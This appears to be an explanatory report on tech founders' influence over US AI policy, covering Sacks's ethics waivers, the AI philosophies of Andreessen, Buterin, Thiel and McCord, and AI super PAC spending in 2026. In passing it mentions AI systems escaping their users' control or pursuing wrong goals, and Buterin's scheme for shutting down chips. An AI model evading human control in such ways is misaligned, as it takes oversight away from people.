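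When the *All-In* podcast planned to host Trump's AI summit that July, it asked sponsors for $1 million each in return for a private reception and other events. Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, was worried about appearances and insisted on a second host, which restrained Sacks more than the written rules did. Sacks's spokeswoman said the reception never took place and *All-In* lost money on the summit.

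### Sacks's reply and his critics

Sacks said on his podcast that he had sold hundreds of millions of dollars of investments "at a substantial cost to my net worth". He stressed that the Office of Government Ethics had approved his waivers and found no conflicts among his firm's investments. He hired a defamation law firm, which sent letters to *The New York Times* while the newspaper was preparing its article. The *Times* stood by its reporting.

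The first claim is plausible, because Sacks sold stakes in large AI companies during a boom. But his filings do not give the dates of the sales, which are needed to calculate what they cost him. The second claim makes the process sound more independent than it was, since the White House granted the waivers, and Trump had fired the ethics office's director a month before the first waiver.

Kathleen Clark, who studies government ethics at Washington University in St. Louis, called Sacks's waivers "sham ethics waivers" and compared them to "a presidential pardon in advance". She argued that they lacked objective analysis and protected him from prosecution for conduct the statute normally forbids. Any waiver gives that protection, so her objection depends on how many investments these covered and how little evidence the public had. In a May 2025 letter released by the Senate Banking Committee,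 Warren complained that nobody could check the facts in the crypto waiver because Sacks's financial disclosure form was not public.

She and her colleagues also asked how many days Sacks had worked. A special government employee may work up to 130 days a year, and there had been 167 business days between the inauguration and 17 September 2025. Craft said Sacks divided his weeks between Washington and California to stay under the limit, and the White House said it counted only the days on which he did government work. Officials should also count any day in California on which they answer more than a trivial number of work emails, but the White House did not publish a list of the days it counted.

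The former Trump strategist Steve Bannon criticized Sacks on different grounds. "My bigger problem is his judgment," he told NPR, arguing that Sacks cared about the industry's growth and ignored public safety. No conflict-of-interest rule could have resolved that objection, because Sacks could have sold every share and still given the president the same advice.

### From AI adviser to council co-chair

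In March 2026 Sacks stepped down as AI adviser, saying his time as a special government employee had run out, Reuters reported. The limit on days served, rather than the conflict rules, may therefore have ended his role, though only after 14 months. He became co-chair of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology with Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser.

According to Taylor's *White House Announces PCAST Members* (2026), the first 13 members Trump announced include Andreessen, Huang and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, and only one university scientist. In Trump's first term, eight of the council's 15 members came from universities. The order that created the present council, published on govinfo, provides no pay for members beyond travel expenses. The Revolving Door Project, which campaigns against corporate influence in government, argues in *PCAST is Another Lever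 of Corporate Influence* (2026) that executives can use the council to lobby the president without hiring lobbyists. The council can only make recommendations, but its members advise on an industry they own much of, and members of such committees can receive the easier waiver.

Sacks's present influence is uncertain. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) reported in June that he was stepping back from daily AI policy and that Ryan Baasch of the National Economic Council was carrying on his approach. In September, CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* still called him a top Trump adviser on AI and quoted him saying that fear of AI was "becoming a panic". In October, the title of AI czar passed to Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, who will also lead a new White House "Super Intelligence Force" (Duster, 2026, *Trump names national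 intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar*).

### The donor outside the rules

If Sacks had stayed in California and given $10 million to a think tank to write the same AI plan and send it to the White House, he could have kept his shares in xAI, Meta and Amazon. He would have needed no waiver, no count of his working days and no public ethics filings. Sacks has attacked the donors behind AI safety groups for using their money this way, but in government he had to meet conditions that they did not.

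Part of this difference is justified, because an official can commit the government while a donor has to persuade someone who can. Legally requiring everyone who gives to a cause to disclose their investments would also discourage many people from giving. But the justification is weaker when one donor provides most of a think tank's budget and the think tank's staff go on to write the policy.

An adviser with a conflict of interest must disclose it and then sell the asset, stay out of the matter or obtain a waiver, but these rules don't cover people who fund the adviser's think tank. When Ben Buchanan joined the White House in 2021, he had to follow federal ethics rules. Dustin Moskovitz, the main funder of Buchanan's research centre, had no duty to report his Anthropic shares.

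## Founders who promote a philosophy of AI

A founder can also influence AI policy by changing what people think the technology is for. Officials who see AI mainly as a source of growth will write different laws from officials who see it mainly as a danger, even if nobody lobbies either group. Four founders have tried to spread such a view:

- Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the browser company Netscape and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, believes that slowing AI costs lives.
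- Vitalik Buterin, the Ethereum co-founder, wants to speed up the technologies that protect people.
- Peter Thiel, co-founder of PayPal and the data-analysis company Palantir, worries that fear of catastrophe could produce a world government.
- Brendan McCord, who sold two AI companies, wants AI to leave people better able to think for themselves.

### Andreessen on growth and delay

In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, Andreessen (2023) says that everything good depends on economic growth, which can come from more people, more natural resources or better technology. He argues that only technology can sustain growth, because populations in developed countries are shrinking and natural resources are limited. In his view, markets develop technology best because no central planner knows as much as millions of buyers and sellers do. He also cites the economist William Nordhaus's estimate that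 the creators of a technology keep only about 2% of the value it produces, and the rest goes to everyone else.

Andreessen calls AI a "universal problem solver" that could prevent deaths from disease, car crashes and friendly fire. He considers it "a form of murder" if someone dies because AI that could have saved them was held back. He writes that his enemies are bad ideas, not bad people, and lists ideas that he thinks have demoralized society for six decades, including "existential risk", "tech ethics" and "trust and safety".

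The claim about deaths matters most for AI policy, and it depends on how much a delay would reduce the risk of human extinction. Suppose better AI would prevent a million deaths a year, so that a one-year delay would lead to a million deaths. About eight billion people are alive, so if the delay also lowered the chance of extinction by one in a thousand, it would save eight million lives on average. With these invented numbers, the delay would save more lives than it loses if it lowered the chance of extinction by more than one in 8,000.

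The manifesto contains no estimate of that chance. Four months earlier, in the essay *Why AI Will Save the World*, Andreessen had called the idea that AI would decide to kill humanity a "category error" because AI is not alive. But safety researchers mostly worry about capable systems that pursue the wrong goals, which a system can do without being alive.

404 Media's *Marc Andreessen Manifesto Says AI Regulation Is a Form of Murder* accuses Andreessen of "fighting a strawman", since most reasonable people like technology in general. In Noahpinion's *Thoughts on techno-optimism*, the economics writer Noah Smith agrees with Andreessen that technology usually makes life better, but calls himself an "active" optimist, who thinks people must work to make sure it does. Smith's criticism is more damaging because it accepts Andreessen's account of history and still leaves a role for regulators.

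Andreessen answered listeners' questions about the essay on his firm's podcast, and the firm reposted the episode in January 2026 (Horowitz and Andreessen, 2023, *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto with Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz*). According to *Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, a copy of the Wikipedia article, Andreessen permanently blocked the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who published counterarguments to the essay, on Twitter.

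His access to politicians is easy to document. The day after he published the manifesto, Axios' *Civilization depends on more AI, Marc Andreessen says* (2023) reported that Senator Chuck Schumer listened to him and that he would be a star guest at Schumer's AI forum a week later. The manifesto probably did not earn him the invitation, because it had come out only a day before the report. President Trump's December 2025 order against state AI laws fits the manifesto well, but Andreessen's firm had also lobbied for such a measure and spends heavily on elections. Nobody has shown that the manifesto had any further influence on the order.

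### Buterin on speeding up the defences

Buterin responded to Andreessen with an essay in November 2023. He had sought comments from both camps, including from Jaan Tallinn and Sriram Krishnan, a partner at Andreessen's firm who later became a White House adviser on AI. Buterin (2025) develops the essay's idea further in *d/acc*. The name is short for "decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration", and most people call the idea defensive accelerationism.

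He agrees with Andreessen that delaying technology is very costly, but thinks its direction matters too. Better air filters and faster vaccines make everyone harder to attack, for example, without giving anyone power over anyone else. Buterin explains why he wants defence, decentralization and acceleration together by describing what happens when one is missing:

- Without defence, attackers have the advantage. Catastrophe is a constant risk, and someone may seize permanent power by offering protection.
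- Without decentralization, the authority in charge can itself be the danger. He points to the World Health Organization's long failure to acknowledge that Covid spreads through the air.
- Without acceleration, people lose the benefits of new technology, and whoever cheats on the slowdown gets ahead.

Critics in the AI safety community replied that if superintelligent AI is only about six years away, speeding up the good technologies won't be enough, and governments must also slow the dangerous ones. Buterin called this the most compelling argument against his first essay and proposed two measures in response.

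The first is legal liability for harm done with AI. It could fall on users, companies that offer or develop the systems, and even the owners of equipment that an AI hacks. A laboratory that had to pay if an AI took over its machines would have a strong reason to secure them.

The second measure, for use if liability is too weak, is the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for a year or two. A built-in component would shut down industrial AI chips unless they received weekly signatures from three international bodies, at least one of them with no military ties. The signatures would work for all chips or none, so nobody could exempt a favoured company or army. Buterin regards both measures as stopgaps, because he expects laptops to be able to do what supercomputers could do about five years earlier.

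The chip scheme is a good answer to the shortage of time, but it fits awkwardly with decentralization. The chips need all three signatures, so any one body could stop nearly all industrial AI by refusing to sign. This makes a pause easy to start in an emergency, but it also lets each body use the threat of a shutdown as powerful leverage. Buterin's broader case for defence has a different weakness. People usually learn which defences they need from an attack, and they might not survive the first attack by a superintelligent AI.

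Matt Clifford, who co-founded the London investment firm Entrepreneur First, has done the most to spread the idea. *Introducing def/acc at EF* (Clifford, 2024) recommends Buterin's essay and announces a programme for founders of defensive technology companies. The firm invests $125,000 in each company it backs for an 8% stake, and another $125,000 that converts into shares later. Reid Hoffman agreed to help launch the programme. Eric Schmidt, Anthropic's Jack Clark and RAND's Jason Matheny agreed to get involved, and Microsoft provided cloud computing credits. The careers charity 80,000 Hours, which Open Philanthropy has long funded, promoted the programme in its interview with Buterin.

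In 2023 Clifford also advised the British government on creating the AI Safety Institute, which Ian Hogarth chaired, and co-led the negotiations for the government's AI summit. The summit took place weeks before Buterin published his essay, so the essay can't have influenced it. Clifford had publicly adopted Buterin's idea by the time he became the prime minister's AI Opportunities Adviser, a role listed in the World Economic Forum's *Matt Clifford*. No decision or document that drew on the idea has come to light, so an effect on policy has not been shown.

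### Thiel on the danger of a world state

Thiel used to pay for research on AI risk. His foundation gave more than $1 million to Eliezer Yudkowsky's institute, now called MIRI. His venture firm was an early investor in DeepMind, and OpenAI named him as a backer when it started in 2015. But in 2025 he called Yudkowsky, the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the climate campaigner Greta Thunberg "legionnaires of the Antichrist".

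Thiel said this in four private lectures in San Francisco for the ACTS 17 Collective, a Christian non-profit. Reason's *I Listened to Over 7 Hours of Peter Thiel's Leaked Antichrist Lectures* (2025) quotes recordings of them. In some Christian traditions, the Antichrist is a false saviour who rules shortly before the end of the world. In the Hoover Institution interview *Apocalypse Now*, Thiel describes the Antichrist as someone who seeks world domination through a single state, and names Nero and perhaps Napoleon as early examples.

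Most of the argument works without the theology. Pieced together from the lectures, his interviews and *EA as Antichrist*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, it runs as follows:

1. Nuclear war, pandemics and AI could each cause a catastrophe.
2. These dangers cross borders, so frightened people will ask for a global authority to prevent them.
3. An authority that could stop dangerous research everywhere would have power over everyone, and its opponents would have nowhere to escape to.
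4. It would also hold back growth, and people in a stagnant economy fight over what there is. AI is the only likely source of fast growth in the near future.
5. People should therefore accept more risk from new technology than they would if catastrophe were the only danger.

Thiel has called this world state "another type of a bad singularity", according to *Peter Thiel Recognizes the Antichrist* (2025). In his account, the Antichrist might bring it about by winning power through constant talk of Armageddon and a promise of "peace and safety", a phrase from Paul's first letter to the Thessalonians. Thiel thinks the United States could be either the main obstacle to such a state or the place where it begins.

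The lectures were supposed to be private, but leaked recordings made them national news. In November 2025, Thiel and Sam Wolfe published the first of two essays in *First Things*, a conservative religious magazine. According to *Corrupting the Katechon*, the theologian Farrow's criticism of Thiel, it was the magazine's second most popular article that year. Catholic Outlook's *Peter Thiel's antichrists, Pope Leo, and the new arms race* reports that Thiel lectured near the Vatican in March 2026 and that the second essay, "The Pope and the Antichrist", followed on 15 July.

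Vice President J. D. Vance is the official most likely to have picked up these ideas, because Thiel funded his Senate campaign. But Thiel complained in the lectures that Vance was "too close to the Pope" and hoped the two would disagree more, so he evidently did not think he had converted Vance on that subject.

Lichtenberg (2026), in *Peter Thiel just gave the public its closest look yet*, objects that Thiel's Antichrist resembles everyone who might regulate his companies. He also argues that the theory ends debate, since nobody can discuss an AI rule in good faith with the Antichrist's soldiers. This goes too far, because Thiel thinks these people serve the Antichrist unknowingly, and one can still argue with people who are mistaken. Other critics attack the theology. Arc Magazine contends that Thiel misreads the passage from Thessalonians, and Paolo Benanti, who advised Pope Francis on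 AI, compared the Rome lectures to a "theological regime change", according to e-flux's *The Algorithm and the Antichrist* (2026).

The *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat raised the most serious difficulty when he suggested to Thiel that the Antichrist could use Palantir's surveillance technology. Thiel replied that he obviously did not think he was helping to bring that about. In the lectures he describes the modern Antichrist as "a Luddite who wants to stop all science". But a ruler who wanted to stop all science would need to know what every scientist was doing, and so would need surveillance tools more than most rulers. In *Taking Thiel Seriously on the Antichrist*, Lonsdale admires Thiel's willingness to take on the subject, but he co-founded Palantir with Thiel and so is not neutral about the company.

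The third step of the argument is also weaker than it looks, because a global agreement does not require power over everything. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has been in force since 1970 without producing a world government, and Buterin cites non-proliferation as a slowdown that has worked so far. Thiel could answer that inspectors can find a uranium plant more easily than a computer program. That is a fair point about enforcement, and it would favour limits on large data centres over limits on software.

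Thiel's dispute with Yudkowsky also shows how little control early support can give a donor. Yudkowsky's institute, MIRI, first hoped to build safe superintelligence and now campaigns for a treaty to stop the AI race. Thiel may have been consistent all along, since he never paid for a campaign to halt AI. MIRI reached a conclusion he considers disastrous, and it could keep working because it had other donors.

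### McCord on autonomy

McCord's first two companies sold for a total of $400 million, according to the Mercatus Center's *Brendan McCord*. He started the Cosmos Institute in 2024 because he disliked both sides of the AI debate. He thought a pause was probably impossible and could invite tyranny, and that accelerationists treated progress as good in itself. He wants developers to build AI around reason, decentralization and human autonomy. An assistant designed this way might ask a user about the weak points in her plan instead of writing the plan for her, as an ordinary assistant would.

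He compares this to the work of the American founders, who turned a philosophy of freedom into law. Data Phoenix's *The Cosmos Institute will ensure AI aligns with human flourishing* describes his version as a "philosophy-to-code" pipeline. It needs people who understand both subjects, and Cosmos pays for several ways to find and train them:

- the Human-Centered AI Lab at Oxford, which Cosmos helped to found;
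- an endowed Oxford professorship of philosophy and AI that carries McCord's name;
- fellowships and small, fast grants;
- an essay contest whose winner attended the lab's launch;
- an annual public lecture.

An endowed professorship gives its holder much of the freedom that Buterin's gift gave the Future of Life Institute. But there is a selection effect in who is chosen. SiliconANGLE (2024) lists Philipp Koralus, the philosopher who leads the Oxford lab, among Cosmos's founding fellows. In the University of Oxford's *Launch of new Human-Centered AI Lab*, he describes the lab's goal as cultivating "philosopher-technologists", which is very close to what McCord wants.

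Jack Clark of Anthropic was another founding fellow. In May 2026 he gave the annual lecture, "Change is inevitable. Autonomy is not", to more than 400 people (HAI Lab, 2026). Cosmos Institute's *Research and Fellowships* also lists collaborators at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft. These connections suit the strategy, because anyone who wants to change how AI systems behave has to persuade the companies that build them. They also give Cosmos a reason not to offend those companies.

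McCord has drawn less public criticism than the other three, perhaps because he has avoided inflammatory language such as calling people murderers or servants of the Antichrist. Rodrigo Ochigame's complaint about the MIT Media Lab applies to Cosmos to some extent, because a company can accept voluntary design changes more easily than a law against manipulative chatbots. Cosmos could reply that a legislature would struggle to define autonomy, while an engineer can test whether people reason better after using a product. That reply would be good if one of the companies changed a major product because of Cosmos's work and published the results.

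McCord's clearest effect on government came before Cosmos existed. He founded the US Defense Department's first applied AI organization and wrote its first AI strategy, according to the Aspen Institute's *Brendan McCord*. He did this work as a public official, so it isn't a result of his philanthropy.

### When a philosophy suits its author's investments

| Founder | Known financial interest | How the philosophy suits it | What he largely leaves out |
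|---|---|---|---|
| Andreessen | A firm that backed AI start-ups such as Character.AI and Mistral in 2023 | It opposes delay and most precautions | Who should pay when an AI product does harm |
| Buterin | Cryptocurrency, mainly ether | It gives blockchains and cryptography a part in protecting the world | How cryptocurrency helps attackers, for example by letting them collect ransoms |
| Thiel | Palantir and many other technology investments | It treats global regulators and tax authorities as a threat | How private contractors could equip a world state |
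| McCord | Proceeds from selling two AI companies; current investments not public | It improves AI through design more than restriction | Binding rules for AI companies |

A philosophy can be right even if it suits its author's investments, just as a drug can work even though its maker profits when people believe it does. The belief may also have come before the investment. Buterin writes that the values behind defensive accelerationism also motivated Ethereum, and if Andreessen already thought technology was the source of everything good, he had good reason to become a technology investor.

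A founder's interests matter more when readers cannot check his claims. Andreessen's manifesto consists largely of statements that begin "We believe", and instead of notes it has a list of "patron saints" to read. Readers must therefore decide how far to trust him, and his investments are relevant to that decision. Buterin's chip scheme requires much less trust, because an engineer who has never heard of him can judge whether it would work.

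An author's interests can also affect which examples come to mind. When Thiel describes the beginnings of a world tyranny, he names tax treaties, financial surveillance and sanctions, and says "it's become quite difficult to hide one's money". These are real powers that a tyrant could abuse. A refugee with the same fear might have started with border controls and police databases, which Palantir's software helps governments run.

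Buterin's list of links between cryptocurrency and defensive technology covers the benefits but not the drawbacks. He is more candid about quadratic funding, a method he helped develop for dividing money among public projects according to how many people support each one. He concedes that it can become a popularity contest and that it neglects important work few people see.

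## Founders' and investors' money in the 2026 US elections

Marc Andreessen backed the opinions in his manifesto with election money. In August 2025 he and other technology donors launched Leading the Future, a network of super PACs with about $100 million to spend on candidates who favoured light regulation of AI. Anthropic and employees of several AI companies later funded opposing groups. By the election on 3 November 2026, AI super PACs had spent a total of $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats, according to Tech Influence Watch, a tracker run by the writer Molly White (cited in Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*).

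### Who paid for Leading the Future

When the group launched, Moore (2025) wrote in *AI Industry Picks up Crypto's Big Money Playbook* that it aimed to "knock off candidates who favor stricter regulation". The group's best-known donors had each sold or left a company years earlier and then gone into AI or start-up investing.

| Donor | Company sold or left | Business in 2026 | Gift |
|---|---|---|---|
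| Marc Andreessen | Netscape, sold to AOL in 1999 | Andreessen Horowitz, which invests in AI | $25 million |
| Ben Horowitz | Opsware, sold to Hewlett-Packard in 2007 | Andreessen Horowitz | $25 million |
| Greg Brockman and his wife, Anna | Stripe, which he left in 2015 | He is president of OpenAI | $25 million of a promised $50 million |
| Ron Conway | Altos Computer Systems, sold in 1990 | SV Angel, which invests in start-ups | Smaller |
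| Joe Lonsdale | Palantir, which he co-founded and left | Venture investing | Smaller |

CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they’re spending on elections* (2026) adds Perplexity, an AI search company, to the list. Of the people in the table, only Brockman helps run a frontier AI company. The investors own stakes in many companies, so they gain when the whole industry grows.

The three largest gifts to Leading the Future, which journalists often call the AI industry's super PAC, add up to $75 million. In June, Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026) used federal filings to put the network's total only slightly higher, so the other donors must have given little by comparison. Two partners in one venture firm supplied about two thirds of the money, and the group's budget mostly reflects the views of three households.

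### One federal standard or fifty state laws

Leading the Future's main aim is a federal law that overrides, or "preempts", state laws on AI. Josh Vlasto, who helps lead the group, told CNBC that he wanted a "broad, national, consistent framework" and that Congress should act soon because people are adopting AI quickly. A developer sells the same model in every state, so without a national standard it may have to comply with each state's AI law.

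That argument is weaker for the best-known state laws on powerful models, in California and New York, because they mainly cover the largest developers, which can afford the lawyers. State rules on particular uses of AI, such as hiring or lending, are a bigger threat to start-ups.

Public First, the main rival network, is less hostile to preemption than its campaigns suggest. Brad Carson, who heads its non-profit arm, Public First Action, told CNBC that if Congress agreed on a comprehensive approach, preemption would be "a natural part of our constitutional order". Both networks say they support some safeguards, but they disagree about how strict the federal law should be and whether it must be in place before Congress overrides state laws. The order matters because AI companies have a strong reason to accept a federal standard in exchange for relief from state laws, and they would lose that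 reason if Congress overrode the states first.

Republicans in Congress had failed several times to override state laws. Steve Scalise, then the House majority leader, said overriding them would be "the foundation of anything we do". Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, said members of both parties disliked "preempting with nothing", though many Democrats had backed a federal minimum standard in a children's online safety bill.

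Leading the Future copied the cryptocurrency industry's method, which relies partly on legislators' fear of attack ads. In 2024 the crypto super PAC Fairshake spent about $200 million on candidates from both parties, and Congress later passed the stablecoin law that the industry wanted.

### Anthropic's money and the rival groups

In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a 501(c)(4) group. Anthropic (2026) argued that people could misuse AI for cyberattacks or weapons, that AI systems could escape their users' control, and that "vast resources" were already going to opponents of regulation. It cited a poll in which 69% of Americans said the government was doing too little to regulate AI. It wanted more transparency from frontier developers, export controls on AI chips, rules aimed at biological weapons and cyberattacks, and no federal preemption of state AI laws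 unless Congress passed stronger safeguards.

Anthropic denied that these policies were self-serving, saying they would bring "more scrutiny of companies like ours, not less". It also wanted the transparency rules to apply only to the most powerful models, which would spare small competitors. These points answer the usual charge that an established company wants rules to keep out newcomers. They are a weaker answer to the charge that Anthropic benefits from export controls, which hold back its Chinese rivals.

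In July, Baeza Garcia (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO donates $1 million to AI regulation advocate super PAC* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had given $1 million of his own money to a super PAC on the same side. In a September essay, he called for regulation of all American frontier AI companies, and OpenAI's Sam Altman and xAI's Elon Musk endorsed it. Legum and Crosby (2026) report in *Corporate mercenary is a bipartisan profession* that Amodei acknowledged government rules would let the leading companies coordinate without antitrust trouble. Companies would need such permission whether they wanted to slow down safely or to stop competing.

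Employees' gifts are easier to interpret, because an OpenAI or Anthropic researcher who owns shares in the company and donates to elect people who would restrict it is advocating against their own financial interest. Curi (2026), in *AI safety money floods into political races*, names Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe of OpenAI and Aryan Bhatt of Redwood, an AI safety research group, among the donors. Public First says it has also received money from Google DeepMind staff.

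Newer groups joined in 2026. Guardrails Alliance, supported by technology workers, has a super PAC and a 501(c)(4). Another new super PAC, Tomorrow Together, announced $4 million in spending three weeks before the election.

Leading the Future provoked some of this opposition. Jacob Eliosoff, who runs a cryptocurrency fund and belongs to New York's effective altruism community, told Curi that he started giving after seeing its early fundraising. He did not want politicians to stay silent for fear of attack by a "very deep-pocketed and ruthless political entity." Like Andreessen, he is an investor spending his own money on politics, though he gave to counter other donors' influence.

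### Money raised and money spent

Announced totals for these groups can be misleading because they may include pledges and money held by affiliates, while election filings cover only what a political committee has received. Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) reported in April that Leading the Future and its affiliates claimed to have raised more than $140 million, almost twice what Leading the Future's federal filings showed two months later. The Brockmans' second $25 million, which never arrived, may explain part of the gap.

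Spending was much lower than either figure. Hashim and Irwin (2026), in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*, put it at $28.4 million in mid-October. They write for Transformer, whose main funder is Coefficient Giving, but they took the figure from public filings.

| Group | Raised | Spent | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future network | Over $140 million by April, by its own account; over $75 million by June, in filings | $28.4 million by mid-October | Axios; Michigan Public; Hashim and Irwin |
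| Public First network | $80 million by the end of June, by its own account | $20 million by early July | CNBC |
| Guardrails Alliance | $11.7 million by mid-October | At least $1.2 million by mid-October | Curi; Hashim and Irwin |
| All AI safety groups and individual donors | Not totalled | $48 million by mid-October | Curi |
| All AI super PACs | Not totalled | $79 million by the election | Stan |

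By mid-October, supporters of stricter rules had therefore spent more than Leading the Future, an outcome few people expected in 2025. The comparison is imperfect because the $48 million includes individuals' gifts and Leading the Future was not the only group on its side. AI executives and companies also gave $42 million to MAGA Inc., President Trump's super PAC, according to Legum and Crosby. That money may have bought more influence over AI policy than spending on any House race could, since Trump appoints the officials who carry out the policy.

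### The contest over Alex Bores

Leading the Future spent more against Alex Bores than on any other candidate. Bores, a Democratic member of the New York State Assembly, co-wrote the RAISE Act, which requires developers of the most powerful AI models to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. In 2026 he ran for the Manhattan House seat that Jerry Nadler was leaving. The district is so Democratic that the party's primary on 23 June effectively decided the race.

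Leading the Future spent $8.2 million to stop Bores, and the Public First network spent more to help him. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, calculates that the two networks together spent $21.3 million on Bores, which implies that Public First spent about $13 million, while Stan puts the figure at about $15 million. Bores finished second to Micah Lasher.

Bores lost, though he should have won if money from the AI networks had decided the race. Nathan Calvin, of the AI policy group Encode, told Axios that Bores was polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved and that the backlash lifted him to "within a few thousand votes" of a seat in Congress. Calvin campaigns for AI regulation, so he has reason to tell the story this way. But Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) also rejected the idea that super PAC money had simply produced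 the result. When Axios asked Vlasto about Bores's defeat, he replied with a statement about the kind of candidates his group would support.

The policy outcome was worse for Leading the Future than the election result. Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and supported a moratorium on building data centres. He later endorsed "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies, according to Hashim and Irwin. A super PAC can defeat a candidate in a primary, but voters choose the replacement, and in this district they were likely to choose another Democrat with similar views.

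Leading the Future could reply that Lasher's call for federal regulation fits its demand for a national standard. It has also said that it supports the final version of the RAISE Act. According to CNBC, Bores had pushed for a stricter bill, but Governor Kathy Hochul persuaded legislators to weaken its reporting duties and penalties before she signed it. These changes brought the law closer to California's. If the industry influenced the Act, it probably did so through the governor's negotiations, months before the primary.

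The $8.2 million could still have been worthwhile if it frightened other politicians, but that is hard to observe because legislators who drop AI bills rarely announce why. The visible cases suggest the opposite effect. In Utah, Doug Fiefia defied White House pressure over his AI transparency bill, attacked AI super PACs during his campaign, and won his state Senate race in the same week that Bores lost. Bores told The Intercept that the spending against him "really served to elevate the issue of AI", according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026).

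### Why Brockman stopped giving

In February 2026 Leading the Future told The New York Times that the Brockmans' second $25 million would arrive within weeks, but it never did. OpenAI employees had criticized the first gift as an attempt by the company's leaders to block regulation. Brockman said he had made the gift in a personal capacity, and in May he said he did not agree with all of Leading the Future's spending decisions.

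*How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026) reports that on 1 June Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, showed employees a draft of a company statement on politics. In the published version, OpenAI said that "no outside political group speaks for OpenAI". This was hard to reconcile with Hashim and Irwin's report that Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, had helped to found the group.

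Ten days after the statement, Brockman told staff in a Slack message that he felt "terrible" that the super PAC had become such a distraction and that he had no plans to give more. *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026) quotes the message, which The New York Times made public on 30 September. In July a group of OpenAI employees had said they would pool more than $200,000 for Guardrails Alliance.

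The withdrawn gift was about 125 times as large as the employees' pool, so staff pressure mattered far more than staff donations. That pressure stopped a gift that election law would have allowed, requiring only that the super PAC name Brockman as the donor. OpenAI needs researchers who could easily find work elsewhere, so Brockman, its president, had a reason to listen to them. Andreessen and Horowitz have no comparable workforce to satisfy. In his message, Brockman expressed regret about the effect on OpenAI but not about the super PAC's policies, and Leading the Future kept the first $25 million.

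Conway also reportedly regretted ever giving to Leading the Future. Hashim and Irwin attribute this to a Politico quote from Jay Carney, a former White House press secretary who works for Conway. They think the group's partisan moves alienated prominent Democratic donors like him. The group reported no new donations in the third quarter of 2026. In October, even Altman said that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

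### What the money bought on 3 November

Both networks had excellent records before the general election, but these are weak evidence of influence because many of the candidates they supported were already favourites. By July, 25 of the 28 candidates supported by Leading the Future had won their primaries, and two had yet to face theirs. Bores was the only candidate supported by Public First who had lost. A super PAC that supports 20 candidates, each with a 95% chance of winning, can expect 19 victories even if its advertisements persuade nobody.

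*How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) reports that Fairshake's side won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite, but only 10 of 18 competitive ones. About half of Fairshake's $154.5 million went to candidates who lost. Crypto accounts for most of White's combined total of $250 million for crypto and AI, including $64 million spent on one Senate race in Ohio, so that total should be used carefully.

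The AI groups mostly avoided close races in the autumn. Sledge calculated in late October that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general elections. Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mainly in safe seats. It spent $200,000 of this supporting Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican who co-sponsored the AI Kill Switch Act. The group opposes strict AI rules and may have hoped for goodwill from a candidate who was going to win anyway.

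Its largest spending on a competitive general election was in South Carolina, where two linked super PACs spent $4.8 million to support the Republican Senate candidate Darline Graham. She lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat who called her "Data Center Darline". *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) gives a slightly lower figure for South Carolina and lists eight other competitive races with AI money, though some of the amounts were for primaries.

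| Race | AI money for the Republican | AI money for the other side | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Carolina Senate | $4.1 million | None listed | Democrat |
| Michigan Senate | $1.0 million | None listed | Democrat |
| Maine Senate | $810,000 | None listed | Democrat |
| Iowa Senate | $171,000 | None listed | Democrat |
| Kansas Senate | $81,000 | None listed | Democrat |
| North Carolina, 1st District | $509,000 | $612,000 | Democrat |
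| Alabama, 2nd District | $960,000 | None listed | Democrat |
| Colorado, 8th District | None listed | $1.6 million | Democrat |
| Nebraska Senate | $263,000 | None listed | Republican |

Republicans received about $7.9 million of this money and their opponents about $2.2 million, but Democrats won eight of the nine races. The candidate's party predicts the results much better than the AI donors' policies do. In Alabama, for example, Public First, which wants stricter AI rules, supported the losing Republican. In North Carolina, Leading the Future supported the Republican Laurie Buckhout and Guardrails Alliance opposed her. Her defeat doesn't show which group spent more effectively, because Democrats also won Senate seats in Kansas and South Carolina that year.

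### Money or public opinion?

Hashim and Irwin argued before the vote that voters "overwhelmingly want AI regulation" and that no amount of super PAC money could overcome this. Chow (2026) writes in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* that anger over data centres helped Democrats win control of Congress. The best evidence for that anger comes from local ballot measures, where choices carry no party labels. Voters sided against data centres in 40 of 41 measures held on the same day as the congressional elections.

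Those votes are weaker evidence of what voters think about the policies that AI donors care about most. A resident may oppose a data centre because of noise or electricity bills and have no opinion on whether Congress should override New York's safety law. The party swing also had other causes, including Trump's low popularity. In July, Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) concluded that candidates were not clearly winning or losing on AI alone, and the November results do not overturn that.

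AI super PACs often avoided mentioning AI. Before the Texas primary in March, a branch of Leading the Future spent about $372,000 on an advertisement that called the Republican Chris Gober a "MAGA warrior". The Texas Tribune (2026) found no explicit mention of AI in it, only support for technology investment to "defeat China". Gober won the nomination, but his victory was not an endorsement of light AI regulation. If such spending affects policy, it does so after the election, because the winner remembers who paid for the advertisement.

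A better test would compare similar districts with and without AI spending, adjusting for each district's past vote and the national swing. This comparison would still need care, because super PACs choose where to spend. The present evidence suggests only that AI money could not prevent Republican losses in a bad year for the party and did not make support for regulation an obvious liability. The money may still have affected how close some races were, or what the winners will be willing to propose.

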